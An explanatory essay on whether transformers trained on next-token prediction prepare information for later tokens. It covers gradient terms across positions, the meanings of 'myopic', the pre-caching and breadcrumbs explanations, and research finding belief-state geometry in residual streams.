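# Do Transformers Trained on Next-Token Prediction Prepare for Later Tokens?

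## How a transformer is trained, and three things "myopic" can mean

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Most large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Developers first train them on next-token prediction, in which the model sees all the text up to some point and should give high probability to the token that actually comes next. Each prediction is scored only on that token, not on the ones after it. Writing good text nevertheless seems to need some foresight, since a poet who wants a rhyme has to choose earlier words that lead to it. Researchers have asked whether the internal states of these models also prepare information that helps predict later tokens. The answer depends on how the network passes information from one token to the next, and on which errors training uses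 to adjust the network.

### Tokens, probabilities and loss

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A vocabulary may hold some 50,000 of them. At every position in the text, the network produces a score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. *Large Language Models*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook on language processing (2026), gives an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the scores are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

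The training text shows which token really came next, and the loss measures how badly the model did. For one position, the cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If the true word is "all", the loss in the example is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82 nats; if it is "that", the loss is about 2.5 nats. Complete confidence in the right token would cost nothing, and spreading the probability evenly over 50,000 tokens would cost about 10.8 nats. Lower is better. The loss for a text of *T* predictions is the average over positions:

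$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\ln p(w_{t+1}\mid w_1,\dots,w_t)$$

where $w_t$ is the token at position *t*.

Training changes the network's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how it turns input into output. The gradient of the loss has one entry for each weight, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradient by working backwards from the loss through every calculation that contributed to it. Training then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process on more text.

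During training, the model always receives the true earlier tokens, a method called teacher forcing. Suppose it gives most of its probability to "the" after "So long and thanks for", but the real next token is "all". It still makes its next prediction from the real text, "So long and thanks for all". Because the model's guesses never become part of its input, the computer can process all positions of a text at once. But when people use the finished model to write, the software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the result.

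Jurafsky and Martin call this phase pretraining and list two more that usually follow it. Instruction tuning applies the same loss to example requests paired with suitable responses. Preference alignment then uses human judgements of which of two responses is better. It often relies on reinforcement learning, which changes the weights based on a reward rather than a fixed text. Most of the debate over foresight is about pretraining.

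### Layers, attention and the residual stream

Each position in the text has its own column of computation. It starts with a vector (a list of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers) that represents the token and its position. The vector passes up through a stack of layers, 12 to 96 or more according to *Transformers* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). Each layer computes something and adds the result to the vector. The running total at a position is called the residual stream, and its value after a given layer is called a hidden state. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, which does no processing itself but keeps whatever a layer adds available to higher layers unless one of them removes it.

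A layer has two parts. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, sum them up as a read followed by a compute. Attention does the reading. It brings information to a position from other positions, as a weighted sum:

$$a_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here $v_j$ is a vector that the layer derives from the hidden state at position *j*, and the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ sets how much of it position *i* receives. The weights depend on the text. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the position of "it" would give large weights to "chicken" and "road", since the pronoun could still refer to either. The feedforward block applies a non-linear function to the vector at each position separately and adds the output to the stream, using the same learned weights at every position.

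The condition $j\le i$ under the sum makes the attention causal, which means that a position can read only itself and earlier positions. So the state at "it" cannot depend on whether the sentence continues with "was too tired" or "was too wide", even though the whole sentence is in the computer's memory during training.

Although every layer adds to the residual stream, adding a vector halfway up need not change the final state by just that vector. A short technical note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, explains why. The later layers take the altered state as input, and because they are non-linear, their own contributions also change in ways that can't be predicted from the added vector alone. This matters for experiments that edit hidden states and observe the effects.

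### One sentence through two layers

Suppose each word in "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" is one token. Training scores the prediction at position 1 ("The") on how much probability it gave to "Eiffel", position 2 on "Tower", position 3 on "is", position 4 on "in" and position 5 on "Paris". A two-layer model could predict "Paris" correctly in the following way.

At the start, each position holds only its own word. In layer 1, attention at position 3 reads position 2, so the stream at "Tower" now also contains "Eiffel". The feedforward block responds to this pair by adding a direction that represents the city of Paris. Also in layer 1, attention at position 5 reads "is", and the combination "is in" indicates that the next word is probably a place. In layer 2, attention at position 5 copies the Paris direction from position 3 into its own stream. "Paris" then gets the highest final score.

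The model could also reach the same answer by leaving position 3 without any information about the city after layer 1. In layer 2, position 5 would then fetch the raw words "Eiffel" and "Tower" and look up the city in its own feedforward block. This puts more work into one layer at one position, but the lookup happens only after the words "is in" have shown that a location is needed. If the sentence had been "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889", a city stored at "Tower" would have been of little use, and a date would have been better. A commenter on the essay *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (2023) compared work done in advance to speculative execution, in which a processor starts on instructions before knowing whether they will be needed.

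When a layer takes information from earlier positions, it can use only what the layer below produced there. In the two-layer model, position 5 can use what layer 1 added at position 3, but what layer 2 adds at position 3 goes only into the prediction of "is". Any preparation for later tokens therefore has to happen below the last layer.

Each position's score depends only on its own next token. For position 3 that token is "is", and predicting it hardly requires the tower's location. Wu and colleagues start by asking why training would still lead the model to store the city at position 3 for use at position 5.

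The pattern also occurs in real models. Elhage and colleagues analyzed a small two-layer transformer with attention but no feedforward blocks, and found a mechanism that uses both layers to carry information between positions. An attention unit in the first layer writes into each position a trace of the token just before it. When a text contains "Eiffel Tower", for example, the position of "Tower" receives the trace "preceded by Eiffel". If "Eiffel" appears again, even much later, a second-layer unit called an induction head finds that trace and raises the probability of "Tower".

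### Three questions in one word

Discussions of this puzzle often use the word "myopic", or short-sighted. The term comes from AI safety research, where some people hoped that a system with no regard for the future would have no reason to deceive anyone for later gain. But the word has several meanings, and a model can be myopic in one sense but not in another. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, which readers in its comments attribute to the pseudonymous writer janus, distinguishes three meanings.

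**Does the model represent the future at all?** The essay uses "cognitively myopic" for a model that does not represent the future, and uses chess to show why next-token training need not produce one. To predict a strong player's next move in a game record, it helps to work out how the opponent would reply and what would follow. This reasoning is about the future, but its only purpose is to get the present prediction right. Next-token prediction therefore rewards thinking ahead wherever the next token depends on what comes later, even if the loss at later positions has no influence on the present position.

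**Does it give up accuracy now for accuracy later?** A model that never does so has what the essay calls value myopia or prediction myopia. The example above illustrates the trade, since the model looks up the Eiffel Tower's location as soon as the name appears, although the next word is almost certainly "is". The essay argues that training a transformer encourages this, because later positions read the earlier states and the training signal flows back along the same route (the next section gives the derivation). It also says that the model "can and will" sacrifice accuracy on the next token for accuracy over a longer stretch. One reader asked whether that would hold for a model of unlimited capacity. Others answered that it would not, because the trade arises only when computations for the present and the future compete for limited capacity. That seems right, but whether a real model is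 short of capacity at a given position has to be measured.

A model is **consequence-blind** if training doesn't reward it for what its outputs cause. Suppose a model is partway through a detective story, and the detective could either name the culprit or declare the case closed for lack of evidence. Closing the case might make the remaining pages far easier to predict, but ordinary pretraining doesn't reward the model for that. The author finished the story before training began, and teacher forcing supplies the author's next word whatever the model predicted. The best policy is therefore to match the odds that the author would have chosen each option. This reasoning assumes that the text is independent of the model. That assumption weakens once models learn from text that models wrote, and it fails when developers reward a model for the results of its own output.

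The last two questions are the easiest to confuse, and a comment under *How LLMs are and are not myopic* pulls them apart with a toy model. The data come in triplets $(x, z_1, z_2)$. The task is to predict $z_1$ from $x$, and then $z_2$ from $x$ and $z_1$. Three components do the work:

$$y=f(x),\qquad \hat z_1=g_1(y),\qquad \hat z_2=g_2(y,z_1)$$

The component $f$ represents the shared hidden state, which $g_1$ uses to make the present prediction and $g_2$ uses to make the later one. Training adjusts $f$ and $g_1$ to reduce the error on $z_1$, and $f$ and $g_2$ to reduce the error on $z_2$. If $f$ is small, training will sometimes lower accuracy on $z_1$ a little to raise it more on $z_2$, and where $z_1$ is easy, it will use most of $f$'s capacity for $z_2$.

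Now suppose that $z_1=0$ always leads to $z_2=0$, while after $z_1=1$ the value of $z_2$ depends on $x$ in some complicated way. Predicting 0 more often would look like a way to an easier future. But $g_2$ receives the true $z_1$ from the data, not the prediction $\hat z_1$, so a biased prediction would raise the error on $z_1$ and gain nothing on $z_2$. The toy system prepares for the future and is still blind to the consequences of its outputs. (It can think ahead as well: if the best guess at $z_1$ depends on what $z_2$ will be, training will push $g_1$ to work out $z_2$.)

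All of this concerns what training rewards. According to the essay, a short-sighted training goal does not guarantee a short-sighted model, because training may produce a network whose internal workings do not mirror the goal.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

The question about accuracy now and accuracy later is the closest of the three to the puzzle of the city stored at "Tower". Wu and colleagues give names to two rival explanations.

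In pre-caching, a model computes something at one position that is useful only at later positions, because training rewarded it for doing so. Wu and colleagues write that the model does this "deliberately", in quotation marks. They mean that errors at later positions shaped what the model computes at the earlier one, without implying that it has intentions.

On the breadcrumbs explanation, the features a transformer computes to predict the next token also happen to help it predict later ones. It doesn't compute them for the sake of those later predictions, and their later usefulness doesn't make the present prediction any worse.

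The Eiffel Tower example is not a clear case of pre-caching. "Is" may be the most likely word after "The Eiffel Tower", but other continuations are possible, and a model that represents the tower as a landmark in Paris can assign those more accurate probabilities. Repeated over millions of texts, that gain might be enough to make the model represent the city at "Tower", even without the error at "in". The trace that induction heads rely on is open to the same doubt, because information that "Eiffel" came just before helps a model predict what follows "Tower", whether or not the phrase is repeated later.

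A network with spare capacity could also pre-cache without predicting the next token any worse, so evidence that a model's next-token predictions are no worse would not show that it prepares nothing for later tokens.

Finding information about a later token in a hidden state also doesn't settle which explanation is right. If a researcher decodes "Paris" from the state at "Tower", it could be there under either explanation. If the model is pre-caching, the city is there because of the loss at "in", two positions later, whereas if it is leaving breadcrumbs, the loss at "Tower" would have put it there even without the loss at "in".

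## Why the training signal reaches earlier positions

The loss at each position measures how well the model predicts one token, but that prediction also depends on computation at earlier positions. To predict "Paris", position 5 uses the hidden state at "Tower", so an error on "Paris" can come partly from the computation at "Tower", and training adjusts that computation too. Wu and colleagues make this argument exact by splitting the gradient into one term for each pair of positions.

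### One gradient, many terms

Write $\ell_j$ for the loss at position *j*, averaged over all the training texts. The total loss for *n* positions is the sum of these (dividing by the number of positions, as the usual formula does, only changes the scale):

$$\ell=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ell_j$$

A transformer uses the same weights, $\theta$, at every position. Suppose instead that each position had its own copy, with $\theta_1$ at position 1, $\theta_2$ at position 2 and so on. In "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", changing only $\theta_3$, the copy at "Tower", could change the prediction of "is" at position 3. It could also change the predictions of "in" and "Paris", because positions 4 and 5 attend to the state at position 3. The predictions at positions 1 and 2 would stay the same, because those positions can't attend to position 3. In general, the loss at position *j* depends on the copies $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_j$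 and on no later ones.

In the real network the copies are identical, and a small change to one weight changes all of them at once. By the chain rule of calculus, the total effect is the sum of the effects through each copy:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j$$

Each term $\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j$ measures how the computation at position *i* affects the loss at position *j*. For the last three positions in the example, the terms form a grid:

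| | Loss on "is" | Loss on "in" | Loss on "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation at "Tower" | present | later | later |
| Computation at "is" | none | present | later |
| Computation at "in" | none | none | present |

The terms on the diagonal train each position to predict its own next token. The terms marked "later", which Wu and colleagues call the off-diagonal terms, encourage pre-caching. A text with *n* positions has *n* diagonal terms and *n*(*n* − 1)/2 off-diagonal terms. The Eiffel Tower sentence therefore has 5 diagonal and 10 off-diagonal terms, while a text of a thousand tokens has 1,000 diagonal and 499,500 off-diagonal terms. But many of the off-diagonal terms link positions that are far apart and may hardly affect each other, so their combined effect could still be weak.

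Ordinary training adds up the losses on all the tokens and adjusts each weight according to the sum. Suppose, with invented numbers, that raising one weight slightly would change the computation at "Tower" in a way that raises the loss on "is" by 0.001 nats and lowers the loss on "Paris" by 0.004. If nothing else changes, the total loss falls by 0.003, so training will raise the weight even though the model then predicts "is" slightly worse.

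### How the signal travels back

In the two-layer model from the previous section, layer 1 stores the city at "Tower" and layer 2 copies it to "in". The training signal follows the same route in reverse. If $h_3$ is the hidden state at "Tower" after layer 1, and $h_5$ is the hidden state at "in" after layer 2, then the off-diagonal term that connects them is a product of three factors:

$$\frac{\partial \ell_5}{\partial \theta_3}=\frac{\partial \ell_5}{\partial h_5}\cdot\frac{\partial h_5}{\partial h_3}\cdot\frac{\partial h_3}{\partial \theta_3}$$

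Read from right to left, the factors are the effect of the weights on the state at "Tower", the effect of that state on the state at "in", and the effect of the state at "in" on the loss for "Paris". Backpropagation multiplies them from left to right. The middle factor shrinks as the attention weight $\alpha_{53}$ from "in" to "Tower" shrinks. If that weight were zero, no signal would come back to "Tower".

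Information has more routes between positions in deeper networks. With a third layer, information from position 3 could also reach position 5 through position 4. The full formula in Wu and colleagues' appendix sums over every such chain of positions.

The training signal can reach earlier positions even though each position can read only itself and the positions before it. The network computes the state at "Tower" without using the word "Paris". Training changes the weights afterwards, and that change affects only text the model processes later. So the model can learn a general habit, such as retrieving the city whenever a landmark's name appears, if that habit lowers the average loss, but it can't learn to store the answer for this particular sentence.

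The training signal would reach earlier positions even if the loss scored only the prediction of "Paris". The gradient would then have five terms, one for each position's effect on that loss, and four of them would concern earlier positions. Computation at those four positions could lower the loss only by preparing for the prediction of "Paris". In ordinary training, each of them also has its own next token to predict, which may require different information.

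Wu and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, gradient descent on the diagonal terms alone leads to a model whose present predictions can't improve as long as its earlier states stay fixed. One condition, forward bias, is roughly that the losses depend more on the weights at the present position than on those at earlier positions. They consider this plausible because earlier positions act only through attention, while the present computation uses both attention and the feedforward blocks. The theorem also requires a strongly convex loss, meaning one that is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, which a real transformer's loss is not. The theorem therefore supports the link between off-diagonal terms and pre-caching, but it doesn't guarantee the outcome of any real training run.

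### The last layer serves only the next token

The last layer is an exception because, as in the two-layer model, no later position reads its output. *information flow in transformers*, a post by nostalgebraist, explains why by comparing the transformer to a computer program that runs once for every word. The program has a series of memory blocks, each with one cell per word, and every run visits each block exactly once, in a fixed order. At each block, the program writes to the current word's cell, then reads that cell and all earlier ones. After the last block, the program still does some computing, but it has no block left to store the result where runs for later words could read it.

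In a transformer, the final feedforward block does this remaining work, so all its off-diagonal terms are zero and training shapes it only to predict the next token.

Whether the exception includes the attention part of the last layer depends on which position each computation is assigned to. Before position 5 can read the state at "Tower", the layer must multiply that state by two sets of weights. One produces a key, which helps determine how much attention "Tower" receives, and the other produces a value, which is the information that attention passes on. Software often computes both at "Tower" and stores them, so one could fairly say that the last layer does a little work there for later positions. Wu and colleagues instead count the key and value weights as part of the computation at position 5, so the exception covers the whole last layer.

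The restriction exists because it allows fast training. If position 5 could read the finished results from position 3 in its own first layer, the computer would have to complete position 3 before starting position 5. Since each layer reads only the output of the layer below, the computer can process all positions in a layer at the same time.

This also affects which layers can best prepare for later tokens. The post compares two memory blocks, one that the program reaches 20% of the way through and one that it reaches at 80%. A calculation too complex for the first fifth of the program can't be ready for the early block. It may be ready for the late one, but later positions then have only the last fifth of their own computation to use it. A useful preparation has to be simple enough to finish early, or so nearly complete that later positions need to do little more with it.

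Preparation also can't lengthen the longest chain of calculations. Information moves up a layer each time it passes to a later position, so no chain from an input word to a prediction can pass through more layers than the network has. Preparing can still save work, because several positions can each do part of it at the same time.

### When preparing costs accuracy now

An off-diagonal term can push the weights in the same direction as the diagonal terms, in which case preparing for later tokens doesn't make next-token prediction worse. Preparation and next-token prediction conflict only when the model lacks the capacity for both. This can happen because a hidden state holds a fixed number of values and each layer can do only a fixed amount of computation at each position. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* predicts that a model will use most of its computation for preparation at positions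 where the next token is easy to predict. For instance, if a text asks for 17 × 24 and then adds "Please give only the number", the model could work on the product while it predicts those easy words.

Suppose the hidden state at some position has room for only one feature, so there is a trade-off between predicting the next token and predicting later ones. Feature A would lower the loss on the next token by 0.10 nats and have no effect on later tokens. Feature B would lower the loss on a later token by 0.30 nats and have no effect on the next one.

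Ordinary training minimizes the sum of the two losses, so it favors B. Myopic training, which blocks the signal from the later loss, favors A. The myopic model's loss is 0.10 nats lower on the next token but 0.30 nats higher on the later one, so its total loss is 0.20 nats higher, which is the myopia gap in this example.

If the state has room for both features, they no longer conflict. Ordinary training can keep both A and B, which lowers the total loss by 0.40 nats without making the next-token prediction worse. A myopic model could also hold both, since B doesn't harm the present prediction, so the best possible myopic model would be just as good. But myopic training doesn't reward learning B, so the model it produces may leave the extra room empty or fill it with something useless, and miss the 0.30-nat reduction from B.

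The outcome also depends on how often B helps later, because training averages over many texts. If B helps in only a quarter of the texts, its average benefit is 0.075 nats, and ordinary training will keep A. The break-even point is one text in three. Benefits also add up across positions, so a feature that helps by 0.05 nats at each of ten later positions has a total benefit of 0.50 nats. A character's name near the start of a long story might give a small benefit like this each time the character returns.

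The gap doesn't show how much accuracy the ordinary model gives up on the next token. If B lowered the later loss by only 0.11 nats, ordinary training would still favor it over A, and the gap would shrink to 0.01 nats even though the ordinary model would still be giving up 0.10 nats on the next token. Wu and colleagues make the same point in general terms when they split the myopia gap into how much ignoring the future improves present predictions and how much it worsens later ones. These two quantities can both be large and nearly cancel out, so the gap alone doesn't measure how much capacity a model devotes to preparation.

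These examples describe the best possible outcomes, which gradient descent may not find. Training rewards storing B at one position only if a later position already makes some use of it, but looking for B at the later position doesn't help until an earlier one stores it. Both parts therefore have to develop together from whatever weak connection the random starting weights provide.

### A toy model with a shared first step

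Caspar Oesterheld proposed the toy model from the previous section in a comment under *How LLMs are and are not myopic*. The model has a shared component *f* and two predictors, $g_1$ and $g_2$, and it also shows which parts of a network can learn to prepare. *f* resembles a transformer's lower layers at a position, and $g_1$ resembles the last layer.

Oesterheld illustrates the difference between *f* and $g_1$ with the Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Given a position *x* in the series, the model must predict the Fibonacci number at that position and then the next one. For *x* = 10, the right answers are 55 and then 89. In this example, $g_1$ is large enough to calculate a Fibonacci number from scratch, but $g_2$ is not.

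In principle, $g_1$ could help $g_2$ by encoding extra information in its answer. Instead of 55, it could output 55.0000000000034, with the previous Fibonacci number, 34, in the last two decimal places. Then $g_2$ would only have to add 55 and 34. Training doesn't produce this trick, because $g_2$ receives the true answer, 55, instead of $g_1$'s output.

Even if $g_2$ received the output of $g_1$, only the error on the first answer would train $g_1$. The extra decimals make that answer slightly wrong, so training would remove them. But the errors on both answers train the shared component *f*. If *f* is large enough, it can calculate both 34 and 55 and pass them to $g_1$ and $g_2$.

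Teacher forcing gives $g_2$ the true answer instead of $g_1$'s output, which matters more for *f* than for $g_1$. If training fed $g_1$'s output into $g_2$ and let the signal flow back through it, the signal would push *f* to influence that output in ways that improve the second prediction. Teacher forcing removes this effect, which Oesterheld describes as pressure on *f* to "trick" $g_1$ into doing calculations that are useful later.

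### Is "next-token predictor" a fair name?

Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that the way a system was shaped doesn't describe what happens inside it, so a language model trained to predict the next token may be doing something more sophisticated. Evolution shaped human brains to promote reproduction, yet a monk can choose celibacy. The essay adds that people learn partly by predicting what they will sense next. A child may learn addition because it helps predict what a teacher will say after "three plus three is", but an adult adding two numbers is doing arithmetic and doesn't experience it as prediction.

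This argument would apply equally to a model trained without the off-diagonal terms, and so without any signal from later tokens, because predicting even one token well can require arithmetic.

On the forum LessWrong, the essayist gwern argued that next-token prediction is exactly what training rewards, and that if a model appears to take later tokens into account, it does so only to predict the next one better. In *All of Veedrac's Comments + Replies*, Veedrac answered that only a very small part of the network is trained solely to predict the next token. Most of it learns what Veedrac calls "conditioned future informativity", which means producing information that will be useful at later positions, given the information otherwise available there.

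Gwern asked what the information would be useful for, if not for predicting a next token. The loss measures only next-token prediction, and in gwern's view, scoring all the positions of a text at once is just a more efficient way to train. Gwern accepted that a lower layer might be preparing for any token in the text, but only because this eventually helps the last layer predict one. Veedrac replied that the weights in the lower layers are not optimized for any single final token. In Veedrac's view, naming the whole network after the loss at its outputs confuses the parts of the training process with what they produce.

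Gwern's and Veedrac's descriptions are compatible because they group the same grid of gradient terms differently, and both groupings add up to the same gradient. Gwern groups the terms by loss, such as the one on "Paris", and adds up the effects of all the positions that contributed to it, so every term belongs to the prediction of some next token. Veedrac groups them by computation, such as the one at "Tower", and adds up its effects on all the losses that follow, most of which concern tokens further ahead. Gwern is right about the objective, and Veedrac is right that it doesn't train each hidden state only for the next token. "Next-token predictor" therefore fairly describes what the model outputs and how training scores it, but is misleading about what its lower layers learn to compute.

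If the last layer is the only one that learns from the next token alone, it makes up about 8% of the layers in a 12-layer model and about 1% in a 96-layer one. The other layers also learn from the next token at every position, and the derivation does not show that the signal from later tokens is stronger.

Veedrac gives a reason to expect a bias towards the next token even in the lower layers. Position *i* has more recent information for predicting the token after it than any earlier position does, and later positions can't help because the token is already part of the text by then. It therefore makes sense for much of the computation at position *i* to go into that prediction.

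The same reasoning suggests that storing details at an earlier position helps little when a later position can get them more easily from the tokens in between. But when a token is more informative about distant text than about the next word, such as a name that the text may mention again, Veedrac expects the model mainly to learn to store information for use anywhere later in the text.

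## What perfect prediction requires a model to keep track of

The gradient argument shows that training can shape a hidden state to help predict later tokens, but not what information is worth storing there. To study that, researchers have used the theory of optimal prediction, which describes what any observer must remember about a sequence to predict the rest of it as well as possible.

The theory's central concept is the belief state. If a source of tokens can be in several conditions that an observer can't see, the belief state is the set of probabilities an ideal observer would assign to those conditions. The unseen condition might be the position on an Othello board when the observer sees only the list of moves. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) traces one version of the idea to 1965.

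### A source with three states

A hidden Markov model is a simple source of this kind. At each step it emits a token and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. An observer sees the tokens but not the states. (These states belong to the source, and are not the hidden states of a transformer.) Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate the theory with a source that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit:

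| Current state | Token emitted | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| $S_0$ | always 0 | $S_1$ |
| $S_1$ | always 1 | $S_R$ |
| $S_R$ | 0 or 1, with probability 1/2 each | $S_0$ |

Suppose an observer knows these rules but starts at an unknown point in the cycle. The observer's initial belief is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) for $S_0$, $S_1$ and $S_R$. If the first token is 0, the source was either in $S_0$, which always emits 0, or in $S_R$, which emits 0 half the time. These cases have probabilities of 1/3 and 1/6. After emitting the token, the source moves from $S_0$ to $S_1$ or from $S_R$ to $S_0$, so $S_1$ now has a weight of 1/3 and $S_0$ has 1/6. Dividing both by their sum, 1/2, gives a new belief of (1/3, 2/3, 0).

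If the second token is 1, it can only have come from $S_1$. The source must now be in $S_R$, and the belief is (0, 0, 1).

In general, if $\eta$ is the belief written as a row of probabilities, and the matrix $T^{(x)}$ holds the probability of emitting token *x* while moving from each state to each other state, the new belief is

$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The denominator is the probability that the observer gave to *x* beforehand.

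The same calculation for other short texts gives these results:

| Text so far | Belief ($S_0$, $S_1$, $S_R$) | Probability that the next token is 0 | Probability that the token after it is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | (1/3, 2/3, 0) | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | (1/3, 0, 2/3) | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 01 | (0, 0, 1) | 1/2 | 1 |
| 10 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The best prediction of the next token is the same after 01 as after 10, but the token after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and probably 1 in the second.

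Suppose the next token is 0 in both cases. After 010 the following token must be 0, and after 100 it must be 1. An observer who had remembered only the next-token probabilities couldn't tell these cases apart. Both texts are equally common, so that observer could do no better than give each digit a probability of 1/2. The resulting loss is 0.69 nats on a token that an observer with the right belief would predict with no loss. To predict well at every step, an observer has to distinguish two pasts whenever some continuation would eventually call for different predictions.

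### A transformer can look back

The argument applies most directly to a recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and carries a single state forward, so it can't later recover anything missing from that state. Shai and colleagues cite a 2001 result by Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield, which implies that the state of an optimal recurrent network must hold everything about the past that helps predict the entire future.

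In a transformer, later positions can reread earlier ones. After 010, position 3 can use attention to fetch the first two digits and work out the belief from scratch, so position 2 needs to have stored only its own token. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) makes the general objection that next-token training creates no inherent pressure to compress the past into a summary at each position, because attention allows such lookups. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that a standard next-token predictor can have a final hidden state that is not a belief state.

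Shai and colleagues accept that the implication for transformers is "much less obvious". They hypothesize that an optimal transformer represents the full belief at each position but spreads it across the layers, so the final layer alone may not contain it. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it concerns only the vector that the network turns into next-token probabilities.

So we can tell from the theory what information must be available when a model makes a prediction, but not which position must compute it or whether computing it early makes the current prediction worse.

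### A fractal in the last layer

Shai and colleagues tested whether trained transformers hold belief states anyway. One of their sources, called Mess3, has three states and three tokens. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2026) used a version in which the source stays in the same state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits its new state's most likely token with probability 0.85 and each of the other tokens with probability 0.075. Every state can emit every token, so the observer is never certain which state the source is in.

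The three probabilities in a belief add up to 1, so each belief is a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each of the three tokens has its own rule for moving a belief from one point to another. Applying these rules over and over produces a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales.

The researchers trained a transformer on next-token prediction with Mess3 sequences, without showing it the states. They then ran every possible input sequence through it and recorded the final value of the residual stream, a vector *a* of 64 numbers. For each input they also calculated the ideal belief *b*. They used linear regression to find the matrix *W* and vector *c* that brought $Wa+c$ closest to *b* on average. When they plotted $Wa+c$ for every input, the fractal appeared.

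A regression on 64 numbers might find a pattern that isn't there, so they ran several checks. The fractal also appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and plotted the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, all the points collapsed to the center of the triangle. The fit also improved gradually during training, as did the model's predictions.

This is good evidence that the network represents beliefs about the source, but only weak evidence that it prepares for later tokens. In Mess3, different beliefs give different next-token probabilities, so a network that represented only those probabilities could produce the same fractal. The researchers also read the beliefs from the last layer's output, which no later position can use.

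Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how a transformer with a single layer computes these beliefs. The exact update goes through the text one token at a time, but attention has to combine all the earlier tokens at once. They found that it approximates the belief at position *d* by a sum:

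$$\pi+\sum_{s=1}^{d}\left[\Pr(S_d\mid z_s)-\pi\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the belief before any tokens, $S_d$ is the state of the source at position *d*, and $z_s$ is the token at position *s*. Each token contributes the change in belief it would cause if it were the only one the observer had seen. In Mess3 this contribution is multiplied by 1 − 3*x* with every step back, where *x* is the probability of moving to each other state. For *x* = 0.15, a token counts for 55% as much after one step and about 30% after two, and the attention weights in the trained network fell off at this rate. The sum produces a fractal that differs from the correct one, and the feedforward block then transforms it into nearly the right shape.

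The factor is negative when *x* is above 1/3, so the contributions should alternate in sign. Attention weights can't be negative, and a network with one attention unit did worse on these sources. A network with a second unit to supply the negative terms found the predicted solution.

Finding belief states in a transformer is not in itself evidence of pre-caching, because they also appear in a one-layer network, which has no way to pre-cache them. Attention in such a network reads only the raw tokens and their positions, so each position computes its belief state anew and no later position uses the result.

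### Differences that the next token doesn't reveal

Shai and colleagues also used a source that is a better test. It emits two random bits and then their XOR, which is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. An observer who starts at an unknown point in the sequence can reach 36 different beliefs about the source's state, many of which give the same next-token probabilities.

Suppose the observer knows that a new group of three has just begun. If its first digit is 0, the next two will be 00 or 11; if it is 1, they will be 01 or 10. Either way, the second and third digits are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the first digit determines only whether they match. Decoding either one on its own from the hidden state after the first digit would therefore do no better than chance, even if the state held all the information available at that point.

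The regression could not recover the beliefs well from any single layer, including the final one, but it succeeded when the researchers joined the vectors from all the layers into one. The R² (the share of the variation that a fit explains) between the distances separating pairs of beliefs in the network and the true distances was 0.95. It was only 0.31 when the network's distances were compared with those between next-token probabilities. So the network held distinctions that it didn't need for predicting the next token.

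The weak result in the final layer fits the gradient argument, since training shapes that layer only to predict the next token. Either pre-caching or breadcrumbs could explain the extra distinctions in the earlier layers. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the network has to work out whether the next digit completes a group of three in order to predict the next token. In doing so, it may record its exact place in the group, which later predictions also need.

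Shai and colleagues also mention a hand-built transformer that solves the XOR task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The task therefore doesn't require the linear form they found, which results from training.

### Imperfect predictors and larger models

The theory describes perfect prediction, which real models don't achieve. If a model's next-token probabilities are exactly right after every possible text, multiplying them gives the right probability for every longer continuation. But a model whose probabilities are nearly right after almost every text can still miss most of the structure.

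In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A predictor that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 uses no information about the board, yet it proposes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. They also trained transformers on directions from taxi rides in New York. The models almost always produced a legal next turn, but the street map that the researchers reconstructed from the models' output looked little like Manhattan.

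Even on Mess3, longer training may not lead to exact beliefs. Farrugia-Roberts trained 16 small transformers for 10 million steps, ten times as long as Shai and colleagues, and both the predictions and the fit to the ideal beliefs kept improving. But in one run of 100 million steps, the error in the decoded beliefs eventually rose again and seemed to level off. This may be because a transformer of finite size can't represent the exact beliefs and learns an approximation instead.

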